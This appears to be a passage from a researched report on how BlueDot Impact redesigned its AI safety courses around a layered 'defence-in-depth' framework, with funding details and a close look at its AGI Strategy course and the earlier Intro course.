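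### Why BlueDot rebuilt its courses

In a 2025 blog post, BlueDot Impact traced its wider plans to OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model (one that works through a problem in steps before answering). OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, the same month as the first round of the Intro course. The model's results in coding, mathematics and general reasoning surprised even experts, and BlueDot's staff decided that their courses "weren't comprehensive enough for what's coming".

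They interviewed more than 50 experts and read published work on AI safety strategy. They asked how soon dangerous AI might arrive, how costly it would be to control and how quickly its capabilities would spread to people who might misuse them. They also asked whether AI would help attackers more than defenders, and how much evidence governments would need before acting. Experts most worried about misuse tended to propose central government control over the training and use of AI, while those most worried about concentrated power preferred decentralised training and efforts to make society more resilient.

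BlueDot settled on "defence-in-depth", an idea it took from fields such as nuclear power and aviation. Engineers in those fields use several independent safeguards, so that if one fails another may still prevent a disaster. BlueDot divided most AI safety work into five layers:

- preventing the training of dangerous models, for example through treaties or controls on computing power
- detecting dangerous capabilities and actions, through tests and research into how models work internally
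- constraining what dangerous systems can do, through alignment and control techniques
- withstanding the harm they cause, through better biosecurity, cybersecurity and crisis response
- adapting society to AGI, through changes to economic policy and government

This layered approach let BlueDot train people for many kinds of work without deciding which experts were right. It also justified offering many more courses, because each layer needs its own specialists. But the layers can conflict. For example, strict central control over training might help with prevention but also create the concentration of power that some of the experts feared. BlueDot acknowledged that people would "disagree fiercely" about how dangerous a model must be before each layer applies, and said the real debate was how thick each layer should be.

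The plan had three levels, none of which included the Intro course. The starter level had only The Future of AI. The foundational level had four courses: AGI Strategy, AI Governance, Defensive Engineering and Technical AI Safety. BlueDot left the advanced level open until it had hired specialists to design it. It intended to start with the foundational courses in late 2025 and add the rest over the following year. By February 2026 three of the four foundational courses were running, but Defensive Engineering was not on Landes's list.

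BlueDot also had much more money by then. Good Ventures lists a $25.6 million grant to BlueDot from Open Philanthropy, which appears to date from 2025 and comes to about $8.5 million a year. Open Philanthropy says the previous grant, from August 2024, was worth roughly $5 million over two years. Good Ventures' *BlueDot Impact — General Support (2024)* (2024) lists that grant at $2,468,511 and notes that the amount changed in February 2025. The larger figure fits better with the $5 million that BlueDot reports raising in 2024.

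The $25.6 million grant helps explain how BlueDot could afford to expand, but because it was for general support, it is not evidence that the Intro course worked. By late 2026, BlueDot had raised $73.5 million in total.

### AGI Strategy

When BlueDot published the plan, people could only register interest in AGI Strategy. BlueDot was advertising the course by 15 September 2025, the date of a recommendation in the notes to the Into AI Safety podcast episode *Growing BlueDot's Impact w/ Li-Lian Ang* (2025).

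As of December 2026, the course takes 25 hours, spread over five days or five weeks. For each of its five units, participants spend three hours reading and writing, then join about eight others for a two-hour video discussion led by an AI safety expert (BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy*). The table compares it with the other introductions.

| | Jones's proposal | Intro course | The Future of AI | AGI Strategy |
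|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Five sessions | 15 hours | 90 minutes | 25 hours |
| Pace | Self-paced | Five days | Self-paced | Five days or five weeks |
| Admission | Open to anyone | By application, with 20 places advertised | Open to anyone | By application |
| Discussions | None | Small facilitated cohorts | None | Facilitated groups of about eight |
| Main audience | Newcomers, before a core course | People who wanted to understand TAI quickly | Anyone new to AI | People who want to work on making AI go well |

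AGI Strategy is two-thirds longer than the Intro course. If the Intro course followed the same daily routine as the Fast-Tracks, most of the extra time is for reading and writing, which increased from about an hour and a half a day to three hours. BlueDot recommends the five-day version to people who can "clear a week" and the part-time version to those with other commitments. This is more realistic than its earlier suggestion that people could fit the Fast-Tracks around a full-time job.

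BlueDot tells visitors that "Most people start here" about its AGI Strategy course, but it designed the course for experienced professionals who want to redirect their skills, people heading for technical or governance roles, and newcomers who are ready to make big changes. It rejects more than half of applications, according to BlueDot Impact's *Is the AGI Strategy course right for you*. Staff look for people who are already doing something, such as applying for jobs, building things or talking to people in the field, and they ask applicants to consider whether they will act fully on what they learn within six months. They have turned down people with impressive CVs who wrote three-word applications. BlueDot directs people who haven't yet thought seriously about the risks of advanced AI to its Future of AI course.

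The Intro course also aimed to get people contributing to AI safety, but BlueDot had recommended it to people who lacked a basic understanding of machine learning. People like that can now take the 90-minute course, but may want to learn more before committing to a career change. BlueDot no longer has a facilitated course that obviously suits them. They can read the AGI Strategy materials online for free, though without a group to keep them motivated.

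The content has moved in the same direction. The Intro course spent its first day on how AI systems work and its third on the benefits of AI. Neither topic has its own unit in the current outline of BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy*. The course opens with the race to build AGI and what is at stake, then covers the causes of AI progress, the ways AI could cause harm, and strategies for dealing with it. Like the Intro course, it ends with a unit on how to contribute, in which participants choose an area and make a plan. An earlier outline had a "Defence in Depth" unit, built around layers like those in the 2025 plan. BlueDot has since replaced it with a broader unit that includes alternative strategies and objections.

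BlueDot Impact expects people who want to go on to Technical AI Safety to know the basics of how large language models are trained. The Intro course taught this directly, so losing the first day's material could matter to them.

AGI Strategy is also less of a prerequisite than the Intro course was, at least formally. BlueDot required the Intro course or an equivalent for its Fast-Tracks. It recommends starting with AGI Strategy, but people can apply for the governance course without having taken any other BlueDot course (BlueDot Impact's *Frontier AI Governance*).

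BlueDot uses AGI Strategy to find people for later programmes. Its *Announcing Incubator Week v2* describes AGI Strategy and Technical AI Safety as "feeders" for a week in which participants develop ideas for new organisations and pitch them for funding. It also reports more than 2,000 applications by then, apparently for the two courses combined, so the number of people who took AGI Strategy is unclear.

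### Did the Intro course shape its successors?

BlueDot ran the Intro course before it launched AGI Strategy, and both courses have five units, a five-day format, an application process and small facilitated groups. BlueDot may have tried out the format in December 2024 and then built on what it learned, but it does not appear to have said so or to have cited any results from the Intro course as a reason for the new courses. The short history in its 2025 plan goes from alignment to governance and biosecurity without mentioning the Intro course.

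BlueDot's stated reasons are mostly about what to teach. Rapid progress in AI might call for courses on more subjects, but it doesn't explain why a course should last five days or have groups of eight. Experience with several earlier courses, including the Intro course, probably influenced those choices. BlueDot had scheduled 14 rounds of the two main Fast-Tracks for early 2025, so it may have learned more about five-day teaching from them than from the Intro course. The five-week version also has a precedent in BlueDot's governance course. In a 2025 job advert, BlueDot credited Luke Drago, who redesigned that course, with cutting it from 12 weeks to five.

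The Intro course, which had discussions but only 20 places a round, could also have led BlueDot to offer one open course and one selective course. However, Jones had described the trade-off between facilitation and open entry before the Intro course existed, so BlueDot could have reached the same arrangement from his proposal alone.
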